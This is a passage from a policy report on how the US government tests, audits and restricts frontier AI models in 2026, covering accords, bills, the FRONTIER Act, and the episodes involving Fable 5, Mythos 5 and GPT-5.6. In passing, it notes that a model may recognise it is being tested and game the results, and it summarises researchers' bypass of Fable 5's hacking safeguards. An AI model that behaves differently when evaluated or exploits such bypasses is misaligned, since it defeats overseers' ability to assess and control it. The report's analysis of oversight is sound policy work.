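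A public promise may still have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a published commitment can count as deception. But Duball noted that Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan reported that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for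 external auditor*.

Because of the order of these dates, an auditor hired in December may wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check, and the board could meet when those standards are only days old. The companies have set no date for an auditor to finish or publish anything. They will also write the minimum standards themselves, so six auditors could each apply a different test and all report success.

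Businesses choose and pay their own financial auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to set standards for audits of public companies and inspect the firms that do them. AI developers can now hire auditors, but nobody has a comparable duty to check those auditors' work.

| Instrument | Kind | Force | Status |
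|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, on misuse | Process | Voluntary | Second draft, January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2, on automated tests | Measuring | Voluntary | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3, on statistics | Measuring | Voluntary | Published |
| NIST SP 2400-801, on uplift | Measuring | Voluntary | Draft; comments until 22 February 2027 |
| International network's guide | Measuring | Voluntary | Published July 2026 |
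| EU Code of Practice | Mainly process | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Published July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Voluntary, with certification | Published 2023 |
| SB 53 (California) | Process | Law | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Process | Law | In force from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Process | Voluntary | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

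### Who checks compliance

Whoever writes a standard has some reason to conclude that it works, so many industries have someone else check it. The Federation of American Scientists reads Executive Order 14409 as having the NSA director both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it. If that reading is right, a deliberate change would be as hard to detect as an honest mistake. If officials wanted to cover Heron, which scored 21, they could lower a secret threshold from 25 to 20, and Heron's developer would have no way of knowing.

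The Federation of American Scientists bases its proposed remedy on FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud computing services. An independent assessor typically tests a service against published security requirements, and federal officials then decide whether to authorise it. For AI models, federally funded research centres would act as the assessors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University, all with experience in AI and cybersecurity.

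This would improve on FedRAMP in one respect, because the research centres do not depend on developers' money, whereas cloud companies usually pay their own FedRAMP assessors. But several of the centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to tell an important client that its threshold is wrong. FedRAMP's requirements are also public, so a company can dispute a finding. With a classified threshold, an assessor could confirm that the NSA had followed its own rule, but the developer still could not contest the rule. The proposal would work better if the assessors also reported to someone outside the department, such as the relevant committees of Congress.

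Two developers have brought outside evaluators into their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the four groups publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

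An embedded evaluator can see things that a government tester with a few days' access will miss, such as how staff respond to a warning during training. Because METR works inside both companies, it may also be able to make some comparisons between them. But unlike a bank examiner, whose regulator can penalise the bank, METR can only publish what it finds. Its access depends on the company's continued consent, which could make an evaluator cautious about publishing a damaging report. An embedded evaluator could probably serve as the outside auditor under the accord. If so, the company should commit to a period of access that it cannot cut short after bad news.

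### Secret and published standards

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its testing framework, which it had shown only to selected companies. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

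Smaller companies have a practical reason to complain. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the briefings that an uninvited developer would face a complicated choice about whether to join. It would have to decide without knowing what the review involves, while its larger competitors could plan their releases around it.

Officials may fear that publication would help attackers. In cybersecurity the extra help would probably be small, because AISI already publishes the size of its simulated networks and how far each model gets, and anyone can learn what a released model does by using it. Biology requires more caution, because even a task description may point towards a dangerous technique.

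The fear that developers would game a published standard has a firmer basis. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests, whose procedures were public, and to cut pollution only during those tests. Regulators responded by testing cars on real roads in varied conditions. They kept the legal limits on pollution public, and honest manufacturers needed to know them.

Secret questions are useful against memorisation, but they cannot stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. They also do not fully conceal a threshold. A developer could estimate it by submitting slightly weaker versions of a model until officials stopped classifying it as covered. A large company with many models would learn more this way than a newcomer.

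The government can publish the rules of its tests while keeping the questions secret, as schools do with a syllabus and an exam paper. NIST's new programme similarly describes its tests but withholds the data. The White House could publish which kinds of capability count, the number of attempts, whether testers remove safeguards, how long each stage lasts and how a developer can dispute a result. Outsiders with security clearance could check the secret questions, and officials could release old ones once they no longer posed a risk.

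### When competitors agree on standards

Mascellino reported that, under the accord, the six companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Most of them compete to sell AI models, and the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint standard against its harm to competition, and a common method for testing models' hacking skill should be easy to defend. The companies would be in much more legal danger if they also agreed on prices, release dates or which customers to refuse. Some of these subjects could come up naturally in a conversation about safety, since delaying a release is one way to reduce risk.

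A safety standard can also exclude a rival. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they had no immunity from antitrust law. Developers of closed models could do something similar by agreeing to require a control that works only if the model stays on its developer's computers. Such a rule might be justified on safety grounds, but the companies that would profit from it should not be the only ones to judge whether it is.

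The White House's involvement would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices. After the September meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the developers as "moving together as one", according to Duball. Huang was talking about safety, but a lawyer suing the companies would probably quote the remark.

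The companies could reduce the risk by moving their discussions to a formal standards body that admits smaller developers, customers and independent researchers. A 2004 federal law limits the damages such a body faces if it notifies the government of its work, but does not extend that protection to the companies taking part. Having NIST write the standards after hearing from everyone affected would be safer still, because companies have wide freedom to lobby a public agency together and the agency would make the final decision.

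## What a test result allows a government to do

The mildest thing officials can do with a test result is tell the developer in private. The most forceful is to forbid any release they have not approved. In between, they can publish a report, require the developer to fix problems, impose a waiting period, or block a particular release. Each option needs rules about who must prove what, and about what happens if the testers are slow or mistaken.

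| Consequence | Who has to prove what | If the testers are late | If the testers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Nobody; the developer decides whether to believe it | The model launches without the advice | A false alarm wastes some engineers' time; the public never learns of a missed danger |
| Published report | Testers have to convince readers | Customers buy before they can read it | A false alarm costs sales; false reassurance misleads buyers |
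| Required fixes | Officials show a fault, then the developer shows that it has repaired it | The model launches and the repairs follow | The developer pays for useless repairs, or leaves a real fault alone |
| Fixed waiting period | Nobody; every covered model waits | The model launches when the period ends | Safe and dangerous models lose the same few weeks |
| Power to delay or block | Officials show that the model is dangerous | The model launches unless officials issue an order in time | A safe model stays off the market until an appeal succeeds, or a dangerous one launches |
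| Preclearance | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | The model waits | A safe model stays off the market, or a dangerous one launches with official approval |

The main difference between a power to block and preclearance is that, if officials do nothing, a developer can release its model under the former but not the latter. An understaffed office would therefore let dangerous models through under a power to block and hold safe ones back under preclearance.

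How much proof officials should need depends partly on how often their tests are wrong. Suppose they test 20 models a year and one is dangerous. Their test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so only about a third of flagged models are dangerous. If officials briefly delay the flagged models and run a second, independent test that is equally accurate, about 81% of the models that fail both will be dangerous. However, a dangerous model has a 19% chance of passing at least one of the two tests, compared with 10% for a single test. This favours a quick, mild response to one bad result and a stronger one if a second test confirms it. A second test helps much less if it shares a fault with the first, for example because the model can detect that both are tests.

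A government can also respond as a customer. In May, Godoy (2026) reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted the administration to withhold contracts from developers whose models fail a review. A buyer can decline a product on less evidence than a regulator should need to ban it. But the threat of losing government contracts would matter little to a developer that sells mostly to consumers, and the model would still be on sale to everyone else.

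### What cars, drugs and aircraft can teach

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines when he called for binding rules in June 2026, according to Quartz. The United States lets carmakers certify their own vehicles but requires drug companies and aircraft manufacturers to get government approval first.

An American carmaker declares that a new model meets federal safety standards and starts selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some of the cars and tests them. To order a recall, it must show that the car breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect. This works because the tests are public and exact. In one, a car carrying belted dummies hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour, and each dummy's head injury score must stay below a fixed limit. The carmaker can run the same test as the regulator and expect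 a similar score. The EU also uses standard crash tests but requires approval before sale, so having good tests does not oblige a government to accept the manufacturer's own declaration.

Drugs have no single test of this kind, because a cancer treatment and a sleeping pill do different jobs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the companies instead rely on an agreed method, usually a controlled trial for which the company sets the measure of success beforehand. The company has to prove that the drug is safe and that it works, and it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, even if the FDA is late.

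From 1938 to 1962, American law let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug. For testing a new drug on people, the default still favours the company, which may begin 30 days after it applies unless the FDA orders a hold.

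An aircraft manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets detailed rules, such as one that requires a full cabin to empty within 90 seconds through half the exits. When a design has a feature that the rules did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it. AI regulators would often need to write such conditions. Regulators can still approve an unsafe design. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX and approved the plane in 2017. It grounded the plane in 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had not fully explained to the FAA the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes.

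Frontier AI testing meets some of the requirements of these systems, since testers can repeat an attack on a simulated network and a developer could run most such tests itself. But developers can't certify their own models without an agreed pass mark, and there isn't one. Preclearance requires either a pass mark or an accepted method for judging each new model, along with enough staff to prevent a queue. In biology, a good trial of how much a model helps novices takes longer than a month. A short waiting period requires much less agreement, because every covered model waits regardless of its score.

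### Rules in force in the US, the EU and China

Executive Order 14409 lets officials do little more than advise developers privately. A participating developer can release its model when the review period ends, even if officials have not finished their review. Officials don't have to prove anything because the order gives them no power to stop a release.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing and preclearance applies only to its section on testing. A later clause preserves the authority that other laws give federal departments, and the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A voluntary test could therefore provide grounds for a compulsory measure under another law. A developer that expects a bad result to lead to a shutdown has less reason to volunteer for testing. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress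 consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply.

The European Commission has much stronger powers, but a developer can launch a model without waiting for the Commission. After asking for documents or evaluating a model, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the AI Act or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer binding commitments instead. The Commission has to justify its demands, and the developer can challenge them in the EU's courts.

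These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Withdrawing an open-weight model from the market would still have little effect on copies already downloaded.

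Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that before offering generative AI to the public in China, both Chinese and foreign companies must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration that the service meets strict content controls. They must carry out a security assessment and file the results, and a slow official review delays the public launch. Services used only within a company are exempt.

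The Chinese system has numerical pass marks. A national standards committee's 2024 guidance calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Most of the tests concern political and other prohibited content, so a model could pass them all and still be very good at hacking hospital networks.

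Just Security uses the Chinese example to argue that the US could fairly make market access depend on safety tests for all capable models, including Chinese ones. China's rules reasonably answer the complaint that such a condition would be unusual, but they don't help a government decide what score in a hacking test should keep a model off the market.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, calls on Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI's job would be "to conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, then decide whether to launch.

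The requirement would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the limit for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but whether models were tested before release would depend on CAISI's budget. If Congress passed the requirement and left CAISI with $10 million a year, developers might often be free to release models before CAISI had finished testing them.

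Publishing a test result would still put some pressure on a developer. A bank might hesitate to buy a model that CAISI had criticised, and a court might later ask why the developer ignored a warning. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. These incentives are weakest where the harm from a model falls on people other than its buyers.

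Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), also from June, would give the government more power. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for risks involving biological weapons, hacking, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator and publish a risk report at least every six months.

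A government agency could then act if a report was missing or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards on. It could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes this as authority to "block or deter" a deployment.

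Anthropic offers these powers, and several limits on them, as options. The agency might have to sue and persuade a court, with temporary measures available in an emergency. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Under another option, it "may not pursue remedies based on its own assessment of risk".

That restriction would protect developers from an official with a grudge. It could also stop the agency from acting on a danger that its own testers had found but the developer's evaluator had missed. The agency could argue that the evaluator had lacked time or access, but that would be an awkward way to deal with a dangerous model. Anthropic would let a government evaluator eventually replace the private ones, which would solve this problem. The framework also does not require an outside review before each launch, so the agency might often be able to block a model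 only after its release.

The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal framework to replace state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would let state laws stand unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all favoured bodies with the power to limit access to systems they consider too dangerous. OpenAI's plan denies CAISI that power. Either Altman changed his position within six weeks or the three men agree less than Axios suggested.

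### The bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a stalled draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would have written CAISI into law and had it certify private organisations to audit developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 23 July, they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill from the same project, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from Obernolte's office.

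The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the largest developers hire outside verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, rather than require a government test before release. It would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. They would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That aim is sensible but very hard to verify, because someone would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly attack.

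The developer would have 14 days to respond to any fixes the verifier recommended, and the verifier would then have a week to judge the response. A developer that failed to respond could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Under the bill, later regulations would set out when a fix becomes compulsory.

The bill's strongest power would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke an order wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

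The secretary would bear the burden of proof, but it would be fairly light. At a hearing, the secretary would need to show "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill does not define. The secretary could also choose the officer who hears the case. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although congressional committees would get a copy of either within three days.

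One clause would give the Commerce Department a reason to avoid writing standards. Before making a final finding, the secretary would have to conduct a technical assessment using the department's published methods for judging the risk, but only if the department had published any. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods before it uses the power, with an exception for unforeseen dangers.

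The secretary could also limit a model's use by "particular persons or categories of persons", so the bill would allow decisions about named customers, subject to a written order, a hearing and eventually review by a court. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would be an improvement on a private request to a developer. But an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign policy, might avoid the procedure.

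In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page showed no step after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day of its introduction. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Members of Congress were working on several other measures:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make the most powerful developers submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.
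- Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.
- Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
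- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for legislation in October, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes. They had not yet become a bill.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

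### An industry body like FINRA

Google has backed a different kind of tester, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbroking firms pay for. FINRA writes rules for the firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The legal scholar Mark Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June, according to Lawfare.

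In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. Developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Formal rules would follow once the tests had proved reliable, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The leading developers would pay for the body, but its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

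Such a body could pay specialists more than CAISI can, and it would not need money from Congress each year. It would probably be less independent than FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms and does not depend heavily on any one of them. An AI body might have six large members. If they paid equal shares, expelling one would cost it a sixth of its income. A compulsory levy collected by the government would reduce this problem.

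The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that choosing the type of institution was never the hard part. That seems right because an AI regulator modeled on FINRA would still need the pass marks that CAISI lacks, and someone would still have to decide whether failing a test delays a launch.

Lawfare cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing in July. Hassabis wanted the body to be working by the end of the year. The accord that Trump announced in September relies on auditors that the companies hire themselves.

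### A failed test ten days before launch

Suppose Heron is due to go on sale on 20 March. On 10 March, with its safeguards off, it breaks into 21 of 50 imitation hospital networks, over the limit of 15. A model exactly at the limit, with a true success rate of 30%, would score 21 or more only about 5% of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. In ten days, testers can repeat the attack on new networks, check the records for cheating and run the test again with the safeguards on. The developer can strengthen its filters but probably can't retrain the model.

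Under Trump's order, officials can give the developer the test result and ask it to wait, improve the safeguards or release the model to a small group of customers first. The developer could refuse and launch on 20 March without breaking any rule in the order, but it would be taking some risk, given what happened to Anthropic in June.

In the EU, Heron's developer would already have to assess and reduce any systemic risk, but it would not need the AI Office's permission to launch. Officials who learned of the score could ask for the test records and begin talks with the developer. A formal evaluation would be hard to finish in ten days, so a dispute would probably continue after Heron was on sale. If the Commission then found that the developer had broken the Act, it would be more likely to impose a fine because the developer had launched Heron despite a known failure. The developer might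 prefer to delay the European release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop the launch only after concluding that Heron posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of damage above $1 billion. The score alone should not be enough to support that conclusion. A second failure with the safeguards on, together with intelligence that criminals were preparing to use the model against hospitals, would make a much stronger case.

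If the secretary served a provisional order on 15 March, the developer would have until 25 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the secretary would have until 24 April to decide. The order would lapse on 29 April at the latest, 40 days after the planned launch. To keep Heron off the market after that, the secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The developer could then go to court.

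A narrower order might do less damage. Under the bill, the secretary could also let Heron launch on time without its security functions, or keep those functions from particular customers.

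## How the US government came to approve customers in 2026

Before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, American officials were already influencing who could use particular models through private conversations, an export directive and a request to OpenAI. Companies and named officials confirmed some of these steps, but the evidence for the others comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

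| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | The White House opposes giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations | One unnamed official; Anthropic confirmed only that it was discussing new partners with the government |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement; a US official confirmed it |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request | OpenAI's statement |
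| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic's statement; a letter from the commerce secretary |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls on both models | Anthropic's statement; a post by the commerce secretary |
| 7 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for general release | One unnamed source; OpenAI announced the launch date itself |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that early access will need explicit government approval of each partner | Unnamed sources; a White House official said it does not approve releases |

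### The developers' own programmes

Anthropic chose the first customers itself. On 7 April it gave a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies a preview of Mythos through Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic feared that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, and wanted these companies to strengthen important systems first.

By June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic picked organisations whose software was so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more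 than 100 million people.

A 40-bed hospital like Alder Creek would fall far short of that figure. It would benefit indirectly, when the makers of its software fixed flaws that Mythos had found. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools eventually, but wrote that no developer it knew of, including itself, had safeguards good enough to offer them to everyone.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also restricted access to the company's most capable cybersecurity models. In May, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was wary of too much central control over which industries took part. In June, according to ITPro, OpenAI expanded the programme to let security companies build GPT-5.5 into the products they sell. Small organisations can therefore benefit without being on an approved list themselves. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber stayed on limited release. OpenAI also worked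 with the security firm Trail of Bits to help more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, fix reported flaws.

### The White House objects to wider access to Mythos

On 17 April Amodei met White House officials, who called the meeting "productive and constructive". The administration wanted wider access to Mythos at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it opposed giving the model to roughly 70 more companies and organisations, according to an official cited in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says the plan would have brought the total to about 120, and gives security and computing capacity as the two reasons for the opposition.

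The security concern makes sense because every new partner is another place from which someone could misuse the model. The capacity concern is odder, because a shortage of computers has nothing to do with whether a customer can be trusted. Anthropic rejected the capacity concern, telling Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about bringing in more partners (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The company did not confirm the objection, but its reply shows that officials had some part in the discussion.

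If officials did object, they only delayed the expansion. Five weeks later, Anthropic added about twice as many organisations as the disputed plan had included. It said this followed several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, but did not say whether officials had asked it to change the list.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of the expansion. The order made joint selection of trusted partners part of the voluntary framework. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

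Anthropic was already in such a conflict. After the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and O'Brien reported in late June that the case was still in the courts.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

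Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was based on export control law, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American use of that law in this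 way.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

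There was a reasonable argument for taking the report seriously. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the abilities of a model that Anthropic considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. Ten days earlier, the company had written that developers still lacked the safeguards to make such abilities generally available. It released Fable 5 anyway because it had set the new safeguards to block most cybersecurity work, including many harmless requests. An official who learned of one bypass could fear that someone would soon find a worse one.

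Anthropic replied that this bypass had not exposed any of the model's unusual abilities. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos reached a similar conclusion from an analysis of the Amazon research. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them and found them extraordinarily strong.

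On the public evidence, the directive was a poor response to the report. If it had worked as written, it would have prevented a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using the model to help repair the bypass, while still leaving the bypass open to American criminals. Officials may have had intelligence they could not publish, but they also gave the company no written evidence.

Anthropic complied but objected, arguing that no developer can yet prevent every narrow bypass, so a government that recalled models over one would halt nearly all new releases. The company still wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that position and called the government's approach the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

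### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

The government's next intervention was reported on 25 June, when an unnamed source told Axios that the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

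OpenAI confirmed the request the following day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it would begin with a few trusted partners and had told the government who they were. It did not say whether officials could reject anyone. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives a fuller account from the company, in which OpenAI shared names, the government gave feedback, and the first users were customers the government had approved.

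OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 approved customers, so outsiders could not tell what they had in common or whether officials had turned down any others. OpenAI expected to add more customers the next week.

OpenAI gave two explanations for the limited launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Altman posted that it was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned open access. In its announcement, OpenAI also presented the phased release as a response to its own uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools. The company may well have been uncertain, but Altman's post suggests that the government's request kept the model from the public that day.

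OpenAI's tests gave some support to both sides. Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI judged that it had not crossed the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and human testing was to continue during the preview.

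The restriction also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so there was less reason to restrict it. However, OpenAI reported that all three versions were better at hacking when they had more time to reason.

OpenAI did not want this process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners. It accepted the restriction as the quickest route to a general launch. It had also just seen a competitor lose two models. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* said that cooperation did not seem "all that voluntary", and that other American developers now had to plan their releases without knowing what the government would ask.

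The government defended the policy by arguing that these models could help criminals and hostile states, and that limiting the first users reduced the danger. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei for the alarm. Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. But Sacks conceded there was "some truth" in the warning.

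The critics came from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with no law or oversight. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, described an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". They were objecting to the lack of rules, and someone with that objection could still support a restriction made under a published procedure.

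### How the June restrictions ended

A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government would let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators, but Fable 5 remained offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress".

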